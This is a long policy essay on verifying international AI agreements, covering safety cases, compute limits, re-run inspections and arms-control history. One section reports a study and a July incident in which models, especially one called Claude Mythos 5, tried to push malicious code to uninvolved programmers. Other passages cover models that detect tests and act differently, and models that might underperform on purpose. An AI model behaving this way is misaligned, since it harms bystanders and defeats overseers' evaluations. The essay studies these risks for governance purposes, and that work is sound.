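Companies have started to publish reports that look a lot like safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. In March 2026 METR reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its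 evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

By August 2026 the format had become elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer didn't intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them, one based on experience with earlier models and the other on an assessment of the current ones. It rates it "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, one based on experiments with deliberately bad training and the other on a look at the actual training. None of the four is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on their being at least partly independent. Several could fail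 together if models had learned to behave well whenever they noticed a test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which looks like an early and modest case of deference.

Outside reviewers have disagreed substantively with Anthropic. METR reviewed the section of its risk report on AI that automates AI research, with access to a private version and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

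The August report also disclosed that filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company downgraded its February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). When a safety case relies on a safeguard, reviewers evidently need to check that the safeguard is switched on.

Governments have moved more slowly. The British institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers have since sketched a control argument as well as the hacking template. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a duty. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before a signatory puts one of the riskiest models on the European market, it must write a report for the EU's AI Office. In it, the company must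 explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how much safety margin remains, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate this justification, and how it decided to proceed, including any outside advice.

This is affirmative justification, but like the testing in the leaders' call of September 2026, it binds companies and falls due only at release.

### The Venice statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, brought the idea closer to a treaty. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a meeting in Venice, calls for developers to make a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying models above certain capability thresholds. Independent auditors would check it. For models past an early warning threshold, states could also require independent experts to approve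 the safety case before any further training.

That last suggestion amounts to a ban unless approved, though developers would seek approval from their own domestic authorities. An international body would set minimum standards, and states would try to recognise one another's regulatory systems. Ruritania's neighbours would therefore not read the safety case for its 10^27 FLOP run themselves, at least at first. The scientists also want research into how states could verify one another's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs, and they suggest that market access could depend on meeting the standards.

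The scientists set a very high standard. They define a high-confidence safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe, and they cite other engineering disciplines where this is common practice. Two months later, Goemans and colleagues judged that even a complete case covering all of a model's risks didn't seem feasible for a frontier model. Taken literally in 2024, the Venice standard would have stopped every model it covered. Some signatories might have accepted that, but a government should know it before signing.

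### When there is no model to examine

Most work on AI safety cases is about release. Clymer, Buhl, Goemans and their colleagues all mention that a safety case could inform a decision to train, but they concentrate on deployment. Feakins and colleagues think this gets the method backwards. Engineers call an aircraft safe because of choices they made from the first drawings onwards, not because it didn't crash in tests, which are one of many steps.

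This criticism helps supporters of a duty to justify training before it starts, because it means states have plenty to justify at the design stage. Ruritania could explain that it has removed certain virology papers from the training data, that it won't use a training method that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, and that copying the finished model will require two signatures. Reviewers could check all of this before the model exists.

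They would learn less about what the model will be able to do, since the developers' own forecasts are unreliable. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its pilot assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. That argument is reasonable for a model slightly larger than the last one. It is least convincing for a run larger than almost any before it, which is what Ruritania wants.

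The usual reply is to approve the run in stages. Ruritania would justify only the first part, then stop, test the partly trained model and justify the next part. In the hospitals' example, a test about a third of the way through would have given a score of around 6.9%, against a forecast of 5.2% for that point. This would have warned the testers before the model crossed the limit.

Pauses would not be prohibitively expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, three week-long pauses would cost Ruritania about $200 million, compared with roughly $1.4 billion for the whole run. The remaining weakness is that developers would have to rely on tests at every stage, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

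### Models that notice the test

The best evidence on this is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the British institute published in October, after the incident in July. The study gave eight models hacking puzzles in 100 invented settings, all simulated. Each puzzle had a permitted target, and each model started with a summary of attempts that had already failed. The study counted how often a model gave up on the permitted route and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a programmer who maintains free software.

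| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor would look impressive in a safety case, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of it comes from better character and how much from better detection of tests. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

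Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed it was dealing with a real programmer. The zero for GPT-5.5 means less than it seems to, because when that model held back, the main reason it gave was that the attack would be hard to carry out. Opus 5.5, by contrast, mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

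The same researchers replayed the July incident. They took Mythos 5's own summary of its work, from just before it submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A safety case that relies on a model's answers to questions about right and wrong therefore shows very little about what the model will do late in a long, difficult task.

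Later models seem to be getting better at spotting tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators who looked inside the model judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Reviewers of a safety case would need that estimate to correct the test results in either direction.

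Under a treaty, the developer might be more likely than the model to deceive inspectors. MIRI notes that a state could submit a weaker model for testing in place of the real one, and that evaluators in 2026 still can't keep up with frontier models' capabilities. A state could also train its model to recognise the inspectors' puzzles. A bad result would still be informative. If Mythos 5 attacks strangers in 60% of simulated runs, that is a good reason to refuse approval. But a safety case needs clean results, which are much harder to interpret.

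### A case for a conclusion already reached

Engineers have long criticized safety cases. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for over 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the plane. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the method invites this mistake, because people who are asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook other evidence.

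Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety" and suspect that AI developers could end up with it even though their testing is rigorous. They see the same worry in the work of AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

The complaint applies especially to states. By the time Ruritania's engineers write their safety case, the government has already bought 200,000 chips and announced a model for medicine and science, so nobody involved wants to find a flaw.

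Clymer and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer look for evidence that an AI system is unsafe. Reviewers would read this "risk case" alongside the safety case. Auditors would keep checking after approval, and would withdraw it if new evidence undermined the safety argument. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases, not a companion to them. The historical point is fair, but it doesn't tell us whether two opposing documents would work better than one.

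Paying reviewers to find faults seems more promising. An agency could make part of a reviewer's fee depend on finding a faulty step that a separate panel confirms, which would give at least one person a reason to look for problems. The panel would have to ignore trivial faults, or every safety case would fail. The reviewers would also need the freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could still remove unpublished information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether they mattered. A government with a military programme would probably resist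 even those terms.

### A safe model in hostile hands

Suppose Ruritania's defence ministry wants a model for attacks on neighbouring states' power grids, and only the ministry can use it. Ruritania's safety case could still survive a competent review, because the model follows instructions, stays inside its test environments and refuses to help strangers make weapons.

Everything in the safety case may be true. Clymer and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one that reliably behaves as intended, and Ruritania's model does. The access controls also work, ensuring that only the ministry can give it orders. A more convincing case therefore gives the neighbours more reason to fear the model. An inability argument would reassure them, since the ministry can't use a model to attack a power grid if the model isn't capable of it, but Ruritania can't make that argument about a model this large.

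The reviewing body could also require the safety case to rule out attacks by Ruritania itself. Ruritania's engineers would then have to offer evidence about what their government will do with the model, and the body would again be judging purposes.

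## The case for limits that make purpose irrelevant

States could avoid judging Ruritania's purposes by limiting the agreement to promises that outsiders can check. For example, Ruritania could promise that no training run on its territory will exceed 10^26 FLOP. It would not have to give reasons for any run. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be lawful even if the defence ministry had ordered it, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would break the agreement even if the government wanted the model only for medicine.

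The main argument for such limits is that nobody can verify an intention. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers only agreements that are verifiable in theory, meaning that keeping or breaking them would leave evidence that another state could obtain. A rule about where certain chips are located passes this test. Declarations of intent can help build norms, but they are "not verifiable claims", so the report leaves out agreements solely about beliefs or intentions.

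The word "solely" matters because some parts of a purpose leave evidence. Inspectors can't check that Ruritania wants its model for medicine, but they might be able to check that no copy has left the health ministry's data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly assures countries that nobody has diverted their nuclear exports into weapons. It can do this without knowing what the importing government hopes to have in ten years.

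Weapons treaties show how much verification can matter. The Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on a test of peaceful purpose, has no verification protocol. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. States took chemical weapons more seriously, and spent decades solving the problem of verification before they agreed to ban them. A government that expects AI to decide future wars would probably want at least as much certainty that other states were complying.

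A physical test can work between governments that don't trust each other at all. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors needed to know the container's size, and the factory's managers didn't have to explain what their missiles were for.

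### Size as a stand-in for danger

Even some people who work on limits to the size of training runs regard them as a substitute for something better. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that ideal rules might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. They found this goal hard to discuss because the field understood AI safety so poorly, so they used the size of the main stage of training as a "proxy". Their reason still has some force because, as MIRI notes, evaluators have not caught up with the models.

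So Scher and Thiergart don't object to asking for reasons in principle. They doubt that anyone can yet judge the answers.

An advantage of limiting the size of training runs is that size depends on chips. Harack and colleagues point out that a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. They also prefer rules about the sources of power to rules about power itself, and compare this to an agreement on coal and steel instead of tanks. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, calls monitoring the computing used for training the most straightforward verifiable limit, partly because an agreement could compel data centre owners to produce logs.

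But the claim that such limits are observable depends partly on future progress in verification. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread one run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simpler methods, arguing that inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. That may be true where employees can speak freely, but it requires more access than any government has yet offered.

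### How inspectors could check a declared run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the declared uses of chips are what the state claims, and that there are no undeclared ones. For the declared uses, one method is to repeat a small part of the work and see whether it gives the same result. With Ruritania's run of 10^27 FLOP, this could go as follows:

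1. Ruritania divides the run into 1,000 segments. At the end of each it saves a checkpoint, and it keeps the training code and a record of which data the model saw in which order.
2. During the run, it sends the inspectors a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the record, but it will no longer match if Ruritania changes anything later.
3. After the run, an inspector picks some segments at random.
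4. For each of them, Ruritania loads the starting checkpoint, the code and the data into a computing cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster trains the model through that segment again.
5. The inspector compares the result with the next checkpoint in Ruritania's records. Rounding errors can cause tiny differences, but a large one means that the records are wrong.

If Ruritania had faked 100 of the 1,000 segments, an inspector who re-ran 20 would have an 88% chance of picking at least one fake. If it had faked only 10, the chance would be 18%. Re-running 20 segments takes 2% of the original computation, so a trusted cluster of 4,000 chips would need a little under five months, about as long as Ruritania's 200,000 chips needed for the whole run. The records would also take up a lot of space. Each checkpoint of a model with 2 trillion parameters fills 32 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter,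 which leaves room for the running averages that training needs.

Ruritania gives no reasons here, but it still has a burden of production, because the method fails unless Ruritania hands over its records. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A limit on size therefore changes what a state has to prove, but the state must still provide evidence.

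A successful re-run shows that Ruritania did the work it declared, but not that it did nothing else. To check for undeclared work, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which inspectors add up the hours each chip spent on work they have checked and see whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

In a 30-day month, Ruritania's 200,000 chips supply 144 million chip-hours. Suppose inspectors can account for 90% of them. The remaining 14.4 million are enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Ruritania would need about five months to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP unnoticed, but only a day and a half to break the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft. To rule out a breach of that lower ceiling for even one month, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the chip-hours. People who want a low limit because they fear superintelligence are thus asking for a rule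 much harder to verify than the ones in existing laws.

### Ways to fool a re-run

Ruritania could hide some chip time by overstating how long its declared jobs took. If it declared 100 hours for a job that its chips could have done in 70, the re-run would still match, and 30 hours would be free for other work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently a cluster could have done each job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

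Their list of problems also includes how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Ruritania might, for instance, secretly train a large model and have it write the training text for a smaller, declared one. The smaller model would learn some of the larger one's abilities, and every segment of its training would still match the records.

The trusted cluster doesn't exist yet either. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" and conclude that verifying a ban on large runs appears difficult overall. They do think many agreements would be feasible with enough political will and access.

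Re-running works best when the data exist before training starts. It works poorly for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the answers, because the model produces the data as it goes. The inspector must either trust Ruritania's record of those attempts or have the model repeat them. Tiny rounding differences can make the model choose a different token (a word or part of a word), and everything after that token may then differ. If this happens on average once in 100,000 tokens, a 50,000-token attempt will match the original only 61% of the time.

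Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling this kind of randomness. Inspectors could also run the recorded attempts through the saved model to check that it could plausibly have produced them, which takes less computation than generating them again. But they couldn't easily tell whether Ruritania had left out some attempts. If the model had used the internet during a task, they would also need a record of every page it received.

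Negotiators would also have to decide which computation counts towards the limit. Suppose that, after its main stage of training, a model writes 64 equally long attempts at each task and trains only on the best one. By the usual rule of thumb, for each token the model trains on, writing the attempts takes 128 FLOP per parameter and the training takes six. A limit that counted only the training would miss more than 95% of the computation. Scher and Thiergart themselves expected that rules might eventually have to focus on these later stages, or on the use of finished models, instead of the main stage.

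Because of such gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification rather than relying on re-running alone. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could set up the human layers fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

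### From goals to claims that others can check

A limit on size is only one kind of promise that others can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". The Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper on 24 November. It describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Interviews with staff would presumably belong to the first, a re-run to the second, and monitoring devices in a data centre to the third.

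Suppose the goal is to keep Ruritania's model from helping anyone start a pandemic. No inspector can check that directly, but Ruritania could make several narrower claims.

| Claim | How inspectors could check it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run used less than 10^26 FLOP | Re-run some segments and account for the chip-hours | A smaller model might be dangerous |
| The training text contained none of the virology papers on an agreed list | Search the text inside the trusted cluster | The model might work out what the papers contained |
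| The model answers fewer than 10% of a set of virology questions | Test the copy whose fingerprint matches the declared run | The model might do badly on purpose |
| No copy of the model has left the data centre | Watch the cables and storage | Someone might misuse the model inside the data centre |

Two of these claims are about what the model knows or can do, so they overlap with the evidence in a safety case. But Ruritania would not have to argue that the claims show the model is safe. The states would have settled that question when they negotiated the rule, and inspectors would only have to check whether Ruritania had followed it. Baker and colleagues think much of the inspectors' work is the same whichever rules states choose, because inspectors must always establish which models, data and code a state used before they can test them.

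Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies.

Others have made similar proposals this autumn. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) gives game-theoretic reasons for the two countries to cooperate. Harack and colleagues give the standard version of that argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would prefer that both hold back, but each does better by cheating if the other can't tell. If both expect a long relationship and can detect cheating quickly, holding back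 can become the better choice for each.

There is also some Chinese interest in this. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. It also recommends rigorous tests of a model's most troubling abilities before release, so it is not a proposal to regulate size alone. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

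### Harmless giants and dangerous small models

People who want states to give reasons reply that inspectors could verify a size limit perfectly and still miss the danger. Baker and colleagues concede that even if everyone can confirm that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, a separate analysis must show that the rule addresses the problem that worried states.

Some large training runs are harmless. Imagine that Ruritania's weather service uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a forecasting model on decades of satellite images. The model can predict storms but can't write a sentence or hack into a bank. A limit of 10^26 FLOP that applied regardless of purpose would forbid this run, and the weather service would have no way to explain that its model is harmless.

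Dangerous small runs are a bigger problem, and the problem grows with time. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match Ruritania's 10^27 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years. After ten and a half years they would need less than 10^22 FLOP, the size below which MIRI's draft requires no report. The draft's ban on research into better methods is meant to slow this down, but because ideas can be kept in a notebook, the ban would be much harder to police than a limit on the size of runs.

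States could instead lower the limit each year. A limit of 10^26 that fell threefold annually would be about 4 × 10^23 after five years, which is less than the Ruritanian hospitals need for their diagnostic model. The limit would then catch many more harmless projects. The states would also have to agree every year on how quickly methods had improved, which is a judgement about danger even if the result is a number.

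The history of nuclear testing gives another reason to worry about limiting only what is easy to observe. War on the Rocks reports that negotiators of the 1963 test ban failed to agree on a comprehensive treaty and left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades. An AI agreement that covered only the main stage of training might similarly encourage developers to shift effort to later stages.

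A size limit could still be useful. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a limit on training would at least slow down a government that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible. But the limit would need frequent changes and probably a way to exempt harmless projects.

### How exceptions bring the reasons back

The missile inspectors outside the Russian factory could ignore purpose because the banned missiles had no civilian use. Large AI models do have civilian uses, so proposals for size limits tend to include exceptions.

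Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, anyone who wants to exceed the limit has to persuade the agency's executive council. The applicant bears the burdens of both production and persuasion, so the treaty requires affirmative justification, but only from those who ask for an exception.

Companies in the European Union already face a milder version. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer of a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue to the European Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has extra duties but can still sell the model.

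*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that combines a compute threshold with safety audits. Development above the threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A treaty could refuse all exceptions to its limit. In the forum discussion *International treaty for global compute caps*, a commenter objected to an earlier suggestion that a multinational consortium should be free to exceed the limit. The commenter argued that the limit exists because nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely, so it doesn't matter whether the builder is OpenAI, the American military or an international organisation. This argument is consistent and applies even when the purpose is good, but it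 doesn't apply to the weather model, which isn't an attempt to build human-level AI.

A better answer is to define exceptions by what inspectors can observe. The agreement could exempt any model whose training data consist entirely of satellite images and weather measurements. Inspectors would search the data in the trusted cluster and re-run a few segments of training to confirm that Ruritania had used that data. The weather service would get its model without having to persuade anyone that its purpose was good.

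This works for narrow models, but it can't help with Ruritania's general model for medicine and science, because that model's training data would look much like the data for a model with any other purpose. If Ruritania wanted to exceed the limit, it would have to offer evidence about safety or about who will have access, and somebody would have to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

For such a run, the two positions differ much less than they seem. Those who want justification also use size to decide who must justify a run. Belfield's usual threshold for notification is 10^26 FLOP, and nobody proposes that a student with one chip should file a safety case. In practice, a lot depends on how often the reviewing body grants exceptions. Whatever its official name, the system would amount to licensing if that body approved 19 of 20 applications a year, and to a ban if it approved only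 one.

Two differences would remain even with generous exceptions. Below the limit, Ruritania would have to give its neighbours only the records that prove the size of its runs, and nobody could stop a run because the reasons for it seemed weak. If Ruritania exceeded the limit without permission, its neighbours would have to prove only how much computation it had used, which is much easier than proving that the model was dangerous or that the government meant harm.

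## The case against any such duty: closed states can declare falsely

Ruritania could declare a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, let inspectors re-run as much of it as they liked, and train a model ten times larger at a site it had never mentioned. Such a lie would defeat a limit on size as easily as a duty to give reasons. Some critics therefore think states should accept neither, because honest governments would take on the burden of complying while dishonest ones carried on as before.

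These critics worry mostly about closed states, where courts, journalists and whistleblowers mostly can't expose a breach as they can in an open state. Suppose Ruritania is closed and its main rival, Arcadia, is open. If Arcadia's government hid a data centre, an electrician who worked there might tell a newspaper. A Ruritanian electrician who tried that would probably go to prison.

### One side would obey

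Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect American courts to make American companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that nobody in China has to.

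They add that China is behind in AI models and in the chips that run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. Suppose Arcadia is eight months ahead of Ruritania, and a review adds two months to each of Arcadia's training runs. If Ruritania files false papers and never waits, Arcadia loses its lead after four runs, even if the reviewing body approves all four. If both countries waited, the lead would stay at eight months, so the argument assumes that China would cheat.

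Dodge and Hochberg's other main argument is that an inspector would have nothing to look at. The same model can help a lawyer, a scammer and a protein designer in a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a strong objection to any rule about purpose. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this point.

The objection that closed states can declare falsely is weaker against a rule about size. Dodge and Hochberg write that chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity can't be inspected or capped. Yet they want the United States to deny chips, cloud access, manufacturing tools and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which also requires knowing where the chips are. They admit that the present controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and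 at least eleven Chinese entities have tried to rent restricted chips through cloud services. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a government can refuse to sell a chip without knowing what the buyer wants it for. But if customs officers can count chips well enough to block them, inspectors can probably count some of them too.

The prediction about China is based on its record with trade agreements and on the conduct of Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. These precedents are a reason for suspicion, but China might act differently under an AI agreement with different penalties and inspections.

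### What great powers have given up

The history of arms control is a less partisan source of doubt. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which great powers had limited the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute available.

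Several treaties look like exceptions. The major powers renounced biological weapons, but they had nuclear ones, and British analysts thought germs would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, where other states can see them and where few strategists thought they would be useful. It limits deployment but not development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the deployment of defences that barely worked, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

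The proviso about substitutes makes the finding hard to refute, because almost any weapon a state has given up can look replaceable afterwards. Few technologies have also been as important as nuclear weapons or AI. Still, it's difficult to think of a substitute that Washington or Beijing would accept for the most capable AI models, so the precedents give anyone who wants a ban little reason for optimism.

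These objections matter less for lighter duties. A state that only has to give notice of a training run, or hand over evidence about it, can still train whatever it likes. Emery-Xu and colleagues are writing about restrictions on development, such as the ban in MIRI's draft treaty. They think it is too soon to tell whether verified limits would work better than either a club of AI powers that keeps the technology from everyone else or a single international body with a monopoly on it, and they don't conclude that states should refuse to cooperate.

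They do give a reason to avoid rules about purpose. The more finely a rule separates permitted uses of computing from forbidden ones, the more likely inspectors are to discover a breach too late. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling nuclear energy, reached a similar conclusion. It predicted endless disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable, and saw "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. It proposed that an international body control the technology instead.

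### Technologies that resist inspection

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states manage to control some technologies and not others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, inspections will also reveal things the agreement doesn't cover.

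They apply this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, making 29 cases.

| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Use | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Narrow | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Yes | Wide | 16 | Agreements in all, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| No | Narrow | 6 | Agreements in three, with intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology |
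| No | Wide | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". One of its cases is an almost exact precedent for a dispute over declared purpose. In the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The talks failed, as did two later rounds.

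Military and civilian uses of the same technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because their military and civilian rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so each side could tell them apart without inspections, and the two countries then agreed on limits.

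Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Their own results give some reason for doubt. They score chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same on both features: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and industry uses the technology widely while armed forces use it little. Yet they put only biotechnology in the dead zone. States accepted intrusive inspections for chemicals and none for biology, so something besides these two features must explain the difference.

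It also matters that they consider AI as a whole, because a frontier training run is much narrower. Ruritania's would need 200,000 chips and as much electricity as a small city, and few organisations could pay for it. In that respect it resembles uranium enrichment, which can also serve peaceful or military ends, and states let inspectors examine enrichment. But the resemblance will weaken if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year.

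### When a lie pays

Whether Ruritania would lie depends on more than its character. Let *G* be what it gains from a lie that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if someone does, and *d* the chance of detection. If honesty is worth zero, the lie is worth (1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L* on average. It pays when:

*d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is ten times *L*, Ruritania should lie unless the chance of detection is above 10/11, or about 91%. A government that expects AI to decide who dominates the next century might well think the gain is that large.

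This assumes that detection eliminates the gain. Inspectors can destroy an illegal stockpile of nerve gas, but Ruritania could hide a copy of its model before they arrived. It would then get *G* whether or not anyone caught it, so it would gain by lying whenever *d* < *G* / *L*.

| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the liar loses the gain | Detection needed if the liar keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
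| Ten times the gain | 9% | 10% |
| Twice the gain | 33% | 50% |
| A tenth of the gain | 91% | No rate is enough |
| Nothing | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

Detection also has to come in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues want any proposal to compare the time needed to discover cheating with the time the cheater needs to break out of the agreement. Suppose spies and inspectors together have a 20% chance each year of finding a hidden data centre. They would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years, but about a 9% chance within the five months that Ruritania needs for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

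### The Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in March 1975, relied mostly on promises from its parties. A British draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

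American intelligence had monitored the Soviet biological weapons programme for decades, according to *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. But firm evidence came only in late October 1989, when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years.

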